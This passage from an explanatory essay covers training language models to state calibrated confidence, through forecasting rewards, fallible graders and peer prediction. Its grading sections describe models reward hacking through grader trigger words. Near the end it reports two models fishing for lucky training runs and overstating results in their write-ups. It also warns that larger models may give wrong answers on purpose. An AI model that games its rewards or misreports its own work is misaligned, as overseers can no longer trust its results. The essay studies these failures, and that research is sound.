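A calibration reward moves most of that computation from use to training. The RLCR model used an average of 249 tokens per HotpotQA question, including its written analysis of what might be wrong, compared with 92 for the model trained on correctness. With that many tokens, a user could sample the second model fewer than three times, which is too few to measure agreement well. When Damani and colleagues asked the RLCR model to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens and its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding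 the analysis to the correctness-trained model reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

These figures favor training when a model will answer many questions of a known kind, but none of the comparisons gives both methods the same number of tokens per question. The two approaches can also be combined. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers from the RLCR model and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, which gave more accurate final answers than weighting all votes equally.

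### Larger models and the role of the grader

The models trained in these experiments have at most about 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Wu and colleagues included several commercial models but only asked them for their confidence, without training them. On BeyondAIME, GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems and had an AUROC of 0.71 and a Brier score of 0.21. The trained model with 4 billion weights solved 40% but had an AUROC of 0.90 and a Brier score of 0.16. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 had the higher AUROC, 0.84 compared with 0.70 for the small model. Training had given the small model an advantage on the subject it was trained on, while GPT-5's confidence was informative on both benchmarks.

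This kind of test can't show how GPT-5's developers achieved this, or what a calibration reward would do to a model of that size. Larger models might transfer better, just as Qwen3-8B transferred better than Qwen2.5-7B, but they might also be better at finding flaws in a reward. Damani and colleagues warn that rewards based on calibration alone are riskier for larger models, which may learn to give wrong answers deliberately.

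The questions were also unusually easy to grade, since most answers were a name, a number or a letter. Gao and colleagues limited most of the reasoning to 256 or 320 tokens, far fewer than current reasoning models use. When they raised the limit to 2,048, their method kept its advantage on MMLU-Pro, but the models trained with it hit the limit more often than the others, which makes the result hard to interpret.

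The experiments graded short answers in different ways. Damani and colleagues accepted a HotpotQA answer only if it matched the key exactly. Bani-Harouni and colleagues accepted a trivia answer if enough of its words overlapped with the key, and Jenane and colleagues used another language model as the grader. A calibration reward teaches a model the probability that its grader will accept the answer, just as rain forecasters learned the probability of rain at the official gauge. A model trained with a strict grader may therefore look underconfident under a lenient one, even if it judges its answers equally well in both cases. Some of the error on new tasks may come from this change of grader.

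## Training on questions whose answers arrive late

Quiz questions and mathematics problems come with an answer key, so a training procedure can score a model's confidence almost immediately. Forecasting world events is closer to weather forecasting, because nobody knows the answer when the forecaster states a probability. Meteorologists can check a forecast of tomorrow's rain within a day, but the outcome of an election or a merger can take months or years to arrive.

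### How many answers a correction needs

Suppose a forecaster says 70% when the event really happens 65% of the time. Over *n* independent forecasts, the observed frequency has a standard error of about √(0.7 × 0.3/*n*). The 5-point error reaches two standard errors when

*n* = 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² = 336.

A forecast office that covers two 12-hour periods a day makes 336 forecasts in under six months, but only a few of them are 70%. The Philadelphia forecasters used that number 32 times in two years for the period 12 to 24 hours ahead, so they would have needed 21 years to collect 336 forecasts of 70%. An error common to all the forecasts can be detected much sooner. If Philadelphia's probabilities had been 5 points too high on average, the forecasters could have detected it with about 145 forecasts, because most were near 0%, where outcomes vary less. Pooling forecasts from many offices,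 as the national program did, also shortens the wait.

Someone who answers 336 ten-year questions today has to wait ten years for the results, and another ten to find out whether a correction worked. Even then the evidence is thin, because all the outcomes come from the same decade, and one war or financial crisis could push many of them in the same direction. If the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* forecasts contain only as much evidence about average calibration as

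*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, the 336 forecasts are worth 19. A million would be worth 20. Asking more questions can't make up for having seen only one decade.

### Seasonal outlooks

Weather services have a milder version of this problem. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, checked the National Weather Service's forecasts of unusually warm, cool, wet or dry periods. Every month, forecasters gave the probabilities that the temperature in each of 102 areas of the United States would fall in the lowest, middle or highest third of those recorded for that time of year in 1961–90. They did the same for precipitation. The outlooks covered the next month and 13 overlapping three-month seasons, the last of which began about a year later, so some answers took more than 15 months to arrive.

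From December 1994 to December 1998, the forecasters issued about 140,000 of these forecasts, nearly a hundred times as many as in the Philadelphia record. But four years contain only 16 separate seasons, and Wilks notes that a forecast map typically had three major features or fewer. So the number of independent tests was probably closer to 50 than to 140,000.

The outlooks were badly calibrated. On average, the forecasters gave each outcome about one chance in three, but 1995–98 was warmer and wetter than 1961–90, so they gave warm and wet outcomes too little probability. Their overall scores were barely better than if they had always said one third. Yet the temperature outlooks had substantial resolution, even a year ahead, meaning that warm seasons were more frequent when the forecasters gave them a higher chance. The precipitation outlooks had such resolution only up to a few months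 ahead.

Wilks concludes that the forecasters had not recognized the shift in advance, and feedback could hardly have corrected them quickly. A few warm seasons may be luck, and by the time enough have passed to rule out luck, the forecasters have issued years of outlooks. Recalibration could remove the bias and keep the resolution, but a correction fitted to 1995–98 works only if later years differ from 1961–90 by the same amount. Defining the thirds from more recent weather would be quicker, because it requires temperature records rather than resolved forecasts.

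### Treating the recent past as the future

Developers of language models can avoid the wait by training a model on events that have already happened but came after the date of its latest training data. The model has no information about these events, so it must predict them as if they were in the future. People can't practice this way on last year's news because they already remember it. *OpenForecaster* uses past events because real future ones would take at least weeks to provide a useful training signal.

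Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Its traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents works roughly as a crowd forecast of 30%. The training had five steps:

1. The researchers collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved, with the dates on which each one opened, was due to close and resolved.
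2. For each question, they picked a random day between its opening and its scheduled close to serve as the day of the forecast.
3. They retrieved news headlines from before that day and added them to the question.
4. A model with 14 billion weights reasoned about the question and wrote a probability, several times over.
5. The training procedure gave each probability its Brier penalty and adjusted the weights.

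The researchers trained the model on each question only once, in chronological order, because on a second pass it began to memorize the outcomes. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec later showed causes overconfidence.

Ten thousand questions is a small set for this kind of training, so Turtel and colleagues added 100,000 that a language model had written from news articles. But *Curating the Future* reports that training directly on questions generated from daily news made models worse, and that the models improved only after the researchers selected the questions carefully.

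The test used 1,265 later Polymarket questions, such as whether Apple would launch a phone on a certain day:

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model (modified GRPO) | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained model (ReMax, seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market, and made a small model outperform o1, then one of the leading systems. The improvement in calibration is larger than it looks, because with 1,265 questions in ten equal groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance. The trained models were therefore not far from the best measurable result. They still trailed the market, mainly in resolution.

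Turtel and colleagues also simulated a one-share bet on every test question. The trained models made $52 and $54 on stakes of about $430, and o1 made $39. A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still profit if they tend to disagree with the price in the right direction. Nearly all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. But the researchers excluded only questions that nobody had traded, so some of the prices may have been out of date.

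### Larger models and models that search

The method also works on larger models. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B by 27% and halved its calibration error, after which it outperformed a model seven times its size. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion weights, on some 10,000 questions. The model's score on a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. On this logarithmic score, always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The gain is equivalent to raising the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to what actually happened from 65% to 69%. Without Mantic's research and tools, the model gained only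 3 points.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion weights, to search a dated news archive itself, rather than read what someone else had chosen, as in the earlier experiments. They also had it forecast each event on several dates, so that one outcome could score about four forecasts. On 230 later events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale from 0 to 2. Spreading the probability evenly over the options would have scored 0.771. The market still forecast much better. It typically gave the actual outcome about twice as much probability as the model did before training, and about one and a half times as much as the model did afterwards.

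Most of the gain came from how the trained model used evidence rather than from which evidence it found. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. When the same model read the articles found by the trained model instead of those found by the original, the score improved by only 0.011 to 0.016.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to search, and report in *Do Your Own Research* that it finished ahead of four leading commercial models. Its Brier score was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. However, answering 50% every time would have scored 0.250, and the market scored 0.189. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, and they hid the price from the models. Training reduced ECE from 0.185 to 0.128. A perfectly calibrated model would still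 have had an ECE of about 0.07 by chance on the 265 test questions, so the trained model remained clearly miscalibrated.

A few developers wait for real answers. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts and reasoning, and adds the rewards when the events resolve. This rules out leaked answers, but the model keeps changing in the meantime, so a late reward applies to a forecast that the current model might no longer make. This is a small problem when the answer arrives within a day, but if it took ten years, the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

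### What can go wrong with past questions

The most obvious danger is that the model has already seen the answer. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that resolved questions may appear in pre-training data and recommends testing on questions that were still open during training. Training questions can also leak answers to test questions. Mantic trained on questions from August 2024 to December 2025 and tested on a tournament from the second quarter of 2025, so the model could have learned about events after the test questions from its training questions.

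Search can also leak answers, because web pages sometimes carry wrong dates and their owners update them after publication. Turtel and colleagues had another language model flag test questions whose headlines gave away too much. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed text dated after the forecast and had Claude Haiku judge every remaining result. Such filters can also remove legitimate evidence. In one published example, the model was asked on June 11, 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected the first two pages the model tried to open, and one of the model's searches returned only an article from August 2024.

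Leaked outcomes make a model look better than it is when they appear in the test data, and can make it overconfident when they appear in the training data. If some training articles inadvertently reveal the outcome, near-certain forecasts earn the highest rewards on those questions, and the model may keep making such forecasts when the articles don't reveal it.

Questions that resolve early cause a less obvious bias toward "yes", because a question can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the deadline. Suppose 1,000 questions each ask whether something will happen within two years, and 300 of the events will happen, spread evenly over that time. A developer who collects the resolved questions after six months gets 75, all answered "yes". Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, but they describe no such rule for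 their training questions. The choice of forecast date can bring the bias back. Afifi and colleagues set it 7 to 90 days before each question resolved. For an event that could happen at any time, that places the forecast shortly before it happens, and a real forecaster could not choose that date without knowing when the event would happen.

When questions share outcomes, a dataset contains less independent evidence than its size suggests, as with the seasonal outlooks. About a third of Afifi and colleagues' training questions concerned cryptocurrency and finance, where a single market swing can settle many questions at once. Ye and colleagues trained on 3,965 combinations of event and date, but these had only 1,028 outcomes. To allow for this in testing, they grouped all forecasts of the same event when calculating margins of error.

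Finally, the world may change after training, and a test that covers only the next few months will miss slow changes. For example, Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of the failures Alexander cites is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. One such miss proves little, since 5% events do happen, but years of misses in the same direction are harder to dismiss. Some experts whom Alexander consulted still doubt that there is a problem.

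### Parity with skilled forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids leaked answers by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. According to Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the rest are generated automatically from databases of prices, conflicts and other statistics. The benchmark compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that in an earlier round the superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101.

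By July 2026 the superforecasters had probably lost that lead. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and Cassi's ranked above them on market questions. On a preliminary ranking for the database questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

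Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating they normally rely on. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, also suspects that models copy the market prices they see. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that by August 11 no ForecastBench entry had clearly beaten the price it was given, after allowing for the number of entries. The superforecasters' median hadn't either, so parity on these questions may mean only that models and superforecasters are both about as good as the market.

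Newer human forecasts answer part of the objection. Metaculus compares its professional forecasters with AI systems every season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant, though four of the professionals individually beat every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the margin between the teams was 20 points.

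These results show how accurate AI forecasting has become, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of training with a proper score. Cassi's system searches for evidence, combines several models and has another model review their reasoning. As of March 2026, Mantic believed that the models in the most successful tournament entries had not been trained for forecasting. The rankings also use overall scores, which don't separate calibration from resolution.

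### From weeks to years

Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions that resolve within days or months. A model that has learned to be calibrated over weeks may still be badly wrong over ten years, even about the same event. Suppose a government has a 1% chance of falling in any given month and a model estimates 2%. The model's error for the coming month is one percentage point. If the monthly chance stays constant, the government has a 70% chance of falling within ten years (1 − 0.99¹²⁰), but the model's estimate implies 91%.

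Short questions could expose this error, since about 780 independent one-month forecasts are enough to distinguish a monthly chance of 2% from one of 1%. But they can't show whether the monthly chance will stay the same for ten years. Mantic's system has the model describe when an event is likely to happen, then uses that description to calculate the probability for any deadline. This keeps the forecasts for different deadlines consistent, but outcomes from the first few months still can't test the predictions for later years.

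Ye and colleagues found some encouraging evidence over shorter periods. Training on several forecast dates per event, rather than one, improved the Brier score by 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of the outcome and by 0.072 for those made more than 14 days ahead. Training at several distances from the outcome may teach a model how much less weight to give the same evidence when the outcome is further away. Weather forecasters in Philadelphia stayed roughly calibrated at the longer range, but those in Denver became overconfident.

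The closest evidence on forecasts made years ahead comes from crowds. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A crowd's average can be calibrated even when its members are not, so this doesn't show that a single model would do as well. *OpenForecaster* examined a model's predictions for 2025 to 2028, but only for logical consistency, and predictions can be consistent even if they are all wrong.

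A developer could test ten-year calibration today by pre-training a model only on text written before 2016 and asking it about events up to 2026. This would reveal gross overconfidence. But all the answers would come from one decade, so the model's errors could be correlated. If the correlation between any two errors were 0.05, even thousands of questions would provide no more information than 20 independent ones.

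## Training on tasks with no reliable answer key

Many of the tasks people give language models never get a definite answer, whereas even a forecast about the next decade eventually does. Sometimes a fact exists but takes a lot of work to establish, such as whether every sentence in a biography is true. Developers then use a grader that is easier to run, such as a set of tests or another language model, and it makes mistakes. In other cases there is no agreed fact, because people reasonably disagree about whether a poem is good or a policy is fair.

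A calibration reward needs every answer to be scored 1 (right) or 0 (wrong). *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* assumes that each question has a well-defined set of right answers. When that assumption fails, training can still produce calibrated confidence, but the confidence is calibrated to the judgments of whoever or whatever assigned the scores.

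### What a fallible grader teaches

Suppose a grader passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then passes with probability

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69.

Because the reward depends only on the grader's verdict, the model learns to predict that verdict instead of whether its answer is correct. Under RLCR, it gets the highest average reward, 0.476, by stating 69%, the chance that the grader accepts its answer. Honestly stating 60% gets 0.468.

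More generally, let *α* be the share of wrong answers that pass, *β* the share of right answers that fail, and *p* the chance that an answer is right. The best confidence to state is

*s* = *α* + (1 − *α* − *β*)*p*.

Real graders can be about as bad as this invented one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give error rates for two graders on the same set of mathematics problems. A program that compared answers by fixed rules rejected 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. The table shows the confidence that each grader would teach a model to state:

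| Chance of being right | Invented grader | Language-model grader | Rule-based grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.5% | 38.6% | 9.0% |
| 30% | 49.5% | 48.7% | 26.9% |
| 60% | 69.0% | 63.7% | 53.8% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 78.8% | 80.6% |

With the language-model grader, the confidence that scores best always lies between 34% and 84%. A model trained with this grader therefore learns to report at least 34% confidence in answers that are almost certainly wrong, and no more than 84% in answers that are almost certainly right. A developer who tested the trained model with the same grader would find it perfectly calibrated.

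### Correcting for known error rates

If someone knows *α* and *β*, the formula also works in reverse:

*p* = (*s* − *α*) / (1 − *α* − *β*).

The correction turns a stated 69% back into 60%. Developers can apply it after training, as post-hoc recalibration, or build it into the reward. The RLCR reward simplifies to 2*cq* − *q*², where *c* is the grade and *q* the stated confidence. In the example, replacing *c* with 1.08 for a pass and −0.46 for a fail makes its average equal the true chance of being right, so honest confidence again earns the highest reward on average. *Noise-corrected GRPO* applies the same idea to ordinary rewards. It estimates how often the grader flips a reward, then corrects the training signal so that it is right on average.

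The corrected grades vary more than true ones, so training needs more data. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, training needs about twice as many questions to reach the same precision. If the grader's error rates, *α* and *β*, add up to 1, it passes right and wrong answers equally often and no correction can help.

When answers can be checked but checking is expensive, experts can measure the error rates on a sample. If they checked 400 answers and found 240 right and 160 wrong, the corrected estimate of 60% would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. Checking that sample would cost much less than checking every answer in a training set.

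The correction also assumes that error rates are the same for every question, which is often untrue. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without an answer key that rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. A correction based on the average would leave a model underconfident on hard problems. The same grader caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and 17% from a strong one, which suggests that error rates measured at the start of training could be badly out of date by the end.

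### Errors a model can learn to cause

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call a grader's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if the probability also depends on something else, such as the answer's wording.

Models can learn to give right answers even when many of their grades are randomly wrong. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights to write short programs, and inverted all the grades for a randomly chosen share of the questions. With 20% inverted, the model finished within one percentage point of one trained on correct grades, although the margin of error allows for a loss of almost three points. When a small language model did the grading, the best score was 0.70, compared with 0.90 when the computer ran the tests.

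Random grading errors distort a model's stated confidence more than its accuracy. If a grader inverts 20% of its grades at random, a model scores best by stating 80% confidence in an answer that is certainly right and 20% in one that is certainly wrong. Right answers still earn more than wrong ones on average, so training still favors accuracy, but the stated confidence is wrong until someone corrects for the grader's errors.

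Systematic grading errors can also ruin accuracy. Egashira and colleagues trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using deliberately damaged graders. One grader passed any response that contained the word "Certainly", and another passed any that contained "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with an accurate grader, stalled at 64.3% with the "Certainly" grader and fell to 0.6% with the "python" grader. The model trained with the "Certainly" grader mostly added the word to sensible working, while the one trained with the "python" grader wrote code it could not run and made up the result.

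Wrongly rejecting answers did less damage than wrongly accepting them. When the grader rejected right answers in a common format, the model learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as usual. The grader's error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly, because accuracy could collapse even when the grader at first passed very few wrong answers.

These experiments rewarded only correctness. Under a calibration reward, a model that found such a trigger would get the maximum score by using it every time and stating 100% confidence. The grader would then record perfect accuracy and perfect calibration, even if every answer were wrong.

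Some meaningless responses also trigger approval from undamaged graders. Gupta and Joshi report that some language-model graders have approved a single colon as a response, and that in one training run 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Using several graders helps less than expected because they make the same mistakes. In one study, the combined judgments of nine leading models provided about as much information as those of two independent judges.

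Even ordinary program tests make systematic errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) points out that they accept the same wrong programs every time, so more training does not average the errors away. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the experiment, the faulty tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. If the reward had also scored the model's stated confidence, the model would probably have become overconfident in the kinds of wrong programs that the tests accept.

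The software around a grader can also fail. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, investigated why a general-purpose agent trailed a specialized one by 13 points on airline customer-service tasks. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading, and the leaderboard recorded those conversations as failures. Grading them closed the gap. A calibration reward based on the recorded results would have taught the agent to state low confidence whenever it ended a conversation that way, even when it had served the customer well.

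### Splitting long answers into claims

A biography is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong, but a grader can check each sentence. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 8 and 9 billion weights, to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model compared each sentence with web pages on the subject and rated its accuracy. The reward was a logarithmic score of the stated confidence against that rating, averaged over the sentences.

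The table shows how well three methods rated sentences in fixed texts about people and things that chatbot users had asked about. The comparison method, LUQ, checks whether other answers sampled from the same model support each sentence.

| Method | Brier score | ECE | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 |
| Agreement among samples (LUQ) | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 |
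| LoVeC | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 |

The untrained model's confidence was about right on average but barely distinguished true sentences from false ones. LoVeC mainly improved that resolution. It improved on LUQ only in calibration, and a correction fitted to graded sentences might have given LUQ the same improvement. LoVeC was also about 20 times faster than LUQ because it doesn't need repeated samples. Averaging the scores from one version of LoVeC with LUQ's raised the rank correlation by about five points, so each contained some information that the other lacked.

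These results depend on the fact-checker, which was GPT-4o in the tests. On 312 sentences, GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average of two human annotators' ratings, almost as high as the annotators' correlation of 0.91 with each other. But a rank correlation, like AUROC, depends only on order, so a checker that rated every sentence too generously could have the same correlation. A model trained on that checker's ratings would be overconfident.

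GPT-4o was too expensive to use throughout reinforcement learning, so a frozen copy of the model being trained did the grading instead. This is only partly circular, because the copy could read the web pages, and comparing a sentence with a source is easier than recalling the fact. The method helps much less where the sources are wrong or don't cover the claim.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for how well its text helped a reader make forecasts, instead of grading the text itself. They turned a trivia question with a known answer into a request for a paragraph on the topic. The model wrote the paragraph, using phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance" to express uncertainty. A second model, the reader, then used only the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question. The writer's reward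 was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

Readers of the trained model's output made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of output from a model trained only to be factual, with similar or better accuracy. This held for both human and simulated readers, and the simulated readers' forecasts also improved on science and biomedical questions.

The model had never trained on biographies, but its confidence was still reasonably calibrated on them. Accuracy also rose, which Band and colleagues attribute partly to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. The model can also express uncertainty between options that are all wrong. In one example, it gave Ireland and Scotland as possible birthplaces of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, who was born in South Africa.

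### Agreement among a model's own answers

When there are no sources to consult, a developer can use agreement among repeated samples as a measure of confidence. Band and colleagues' method and the sampling-based reward that Jenane and colleagues tested both start with this measure. Band and colleagues sampled many paragraphs and had another model summarize them, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. They then trained on the summaries before starting reinforcement learning.

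Checking how often a model's sampled answers agree can reveal guessing, because guesses vary, but it can't reveal a misconception that the model repeats consistently. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 19 of 20 samples, agreement sets the target confidence at 95%, and a model that states 95% matches the target exactly despite being wrong. If the model had an equally firm misconception about every question, its agreement would be nearly perfect and its accuracy zero. A correction fitted to questions with known answers, like the one Jenane and colleagues used, can fix the average level of confidence but can't show which confident answers are misconceptions.

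Using agreement as the answer key is even riskier. Some developers reward a model for giving its own most common answer. If 60% of its sampled answers are Sydney, training pushes that share toward 100%, and a calibration reward would raise the stated confidence too. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which using a model's own wrong answers as the key lowered its accuracy on a mathematics test by 9 points. Of those supposedly wrong answers, 16% were right, and accuracy would probably have fallen further if all of them had been wrong.

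### Consistency between forecasts

Some errors are visible without an answer key because the forecasts contradict each other. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" should add up to 100%, and an event can't be less likely to happen by 2030 than by 2028.

Removing a contradiction between forecasts improves their total score whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of losing. Whoever wins, one forecast will be off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, for a total Brier penalty of 0.52. Changing both forecasts to 50% lowers the total to 0.50.

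That guaranteed gain is only 0.02, and the rest of the penalty depends on the outcome. A model that gives 90% to victory and 10% to defeat is consistent, but if the candidate loses, its total penalty is 1.62. A model could even pass every logical check by giving 100% to every statement that is true in some invented world and 0% to the rest, and it could still be wrong about every question anyone asked.

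The St. Louis rain forecasts show how little a consistency check may catch. The area forecasts were too low mainly because the forecasters often gave the whole area the same chance of rain as one of its gauges. A consistency check would have missed this and flagged only the far fewer cases in which they gave the area a lower chance than a gauge.

Training on consistency alone would also reward a model for giving 50% to every yes-or-no question and its opposite. It is therefore safer to use consistency as an additional test, or as a small part of a reward that also includes some known outcomes.

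### Scoring reports against other reports

Peer prediction, which economists devised for settings such as customer reviews, replaces the missing outcome with another person's report. Suppose half of a set of essays are good, and two readers each judge them correctly 80% of the time, independently of each other. A reader who finds an essay good should expect the other to agree with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

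The scheme therefore treats the report "good" as a 68% forecast that the other reader will say "good", and "bad" as a 32% forecast of the same event. It then scores the forecast with the Brier score. If the other reader is honest, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.22 and a false one 0.35, so a reader does best by being honest too.

The two readers can score as well or better without reporting honestly. If both always say "good" without reading the essays, each gets a penalty of only 0.10. If both always report the opposite of what they think, each gets a penalty of 0.22, the same as honest readers. Two readers with perfect judgment who reversed their reports would agree on every essay and be wrong about all of them.

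Subtracting how often the readers' reports match on different essays removes the reward for always saying "good". Readers who do that match 100% of the time on both the same essay and different essays, so they score 0, while honest readers score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. But if both readers call the longer half of the essays good, they always agree about the same essay and agree half the time about different ones, so they score 0.50. Two language models with a shared preference for length would therefore score higher by reporting length than by judging the essays. The finding that nine models were worth about two independent judges suggests that such shared preferences are a serious obstacle.

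### Training where answers exist

A developer can avoid all these substitutes by training on questions with reliable keys and hoping the calibration carries over. Band and colleagues' results on biographies are encouraging. LoVeC also transferred in the other direction, from long texts to short trivia answers, and did almost as well as a method trained on trivia. However, the mathematics model remained far too confident on SimpleQA, where it answered only 6% of the questions correctly.

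In all of these cases, researchers could check whether calibration had transferred because the new questions had answers. They can't check this on tasks where nobody can grade the answers. The best available test is to leave one gradable subject at a time out of training, especially subjects most like the real task, and measure how much calibration suffers on it. This test probably overstates how well calibration transfers, since subjects with good answer keys tend to be the well-documented ones that models know best.

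### Taste and values

For some questions, more checking would not help. If people disagree about whether a poem is good, no expert can supply an outcome to compare with a stated 70%. A developer can still define an observable event, such as whether a randomly chosen reader will prefer this poem to another. A proper score then works as it does for rain forecasts, and the model learns to predict readers' preferences. The score does not measure whether those preferences are a good guide to the quality of a poem.

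Rain forecasters disagreed about what a probability of rain meant, but they all learned from the same official gauge readings. When a model judges poems, the developer chooses whose preferences count as the outcome. Models trained on the preferences of critics, teenagers or paying customers would learn to state different probabilities for the same poem, and each could be perfectly calibrated to its own group's preferences.

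A single probability can also fail to distinguish disagreement among readers from the model's own ignorance. A model may be sure that 60% of readers would approve of a policy, or it may think there is a 60% chance that all of them would approve and a 40% chance that none would. If asked whether one randomly chosen reader would approve, it should say 60% in both cases. A developer can tell the cases apart by asking two readers about each policy. In the first case, the two readers agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and in the second they always agree. For questions of value, a developer could therefore ask the model to predict how a group will divide, and score the whole prediction.

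### Overstated results in open-ended research

Research combines most of these difficulties. Checking a claimed discovery can take experts days, and they may disagree about what counts as a discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better post-training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Fable's method did not improve performance, and Sol's achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

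Both models' write-ups overstated the results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. The best score from five runs of a useless method will, on average, be 1.2 standard deviations above the method's true level. Their transcripts show that both models recognized the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable described some of them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on and described the models' own methods at length, although those methods did little.

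Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a fact-checker that checked them sentence by sentence might have passed most of them. A grader that read only the write-up would have rewarded the inflated result. Even the experts' figure depended on a definition, since Sol's method achieved 35% of the human gain on a generous reading and 15% after they excluded the reruns and allowed for its slower training.

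Models also seem to be poor judges of when research is good enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. One recurring problem was that the agents misjudged the standard for publication. There were only two cases, and the researchers may have favored their own approach, but a second model and setup produced the same failures. If models misjudge that standard, their opinions of their own research would be a poor answer key. Their work on more ordinary tasks also needs outside checking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on real tasks.

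A more promising approach is to have the model state, before anyone checks, the probability that an independent rerun will reproduce its claimed improvement. This gives a calibration reward a definite event to score, and it would penalize the model for picking the luckiest of several runs. But detecting a 5-point error in forecasts of 70% takes 336 outcomes, which would cost roughly a million dollars at a few thousand dollars per rerun.

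## Whether a calibrated model is an honest one

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions, gets half of them right and states 50% confidence in every answer. It would be perfectly calibrated even if its internal state separated the right answers from the wrong ones, so that it could have stated 100% confidence in the 500 right answers and 0% in the others.

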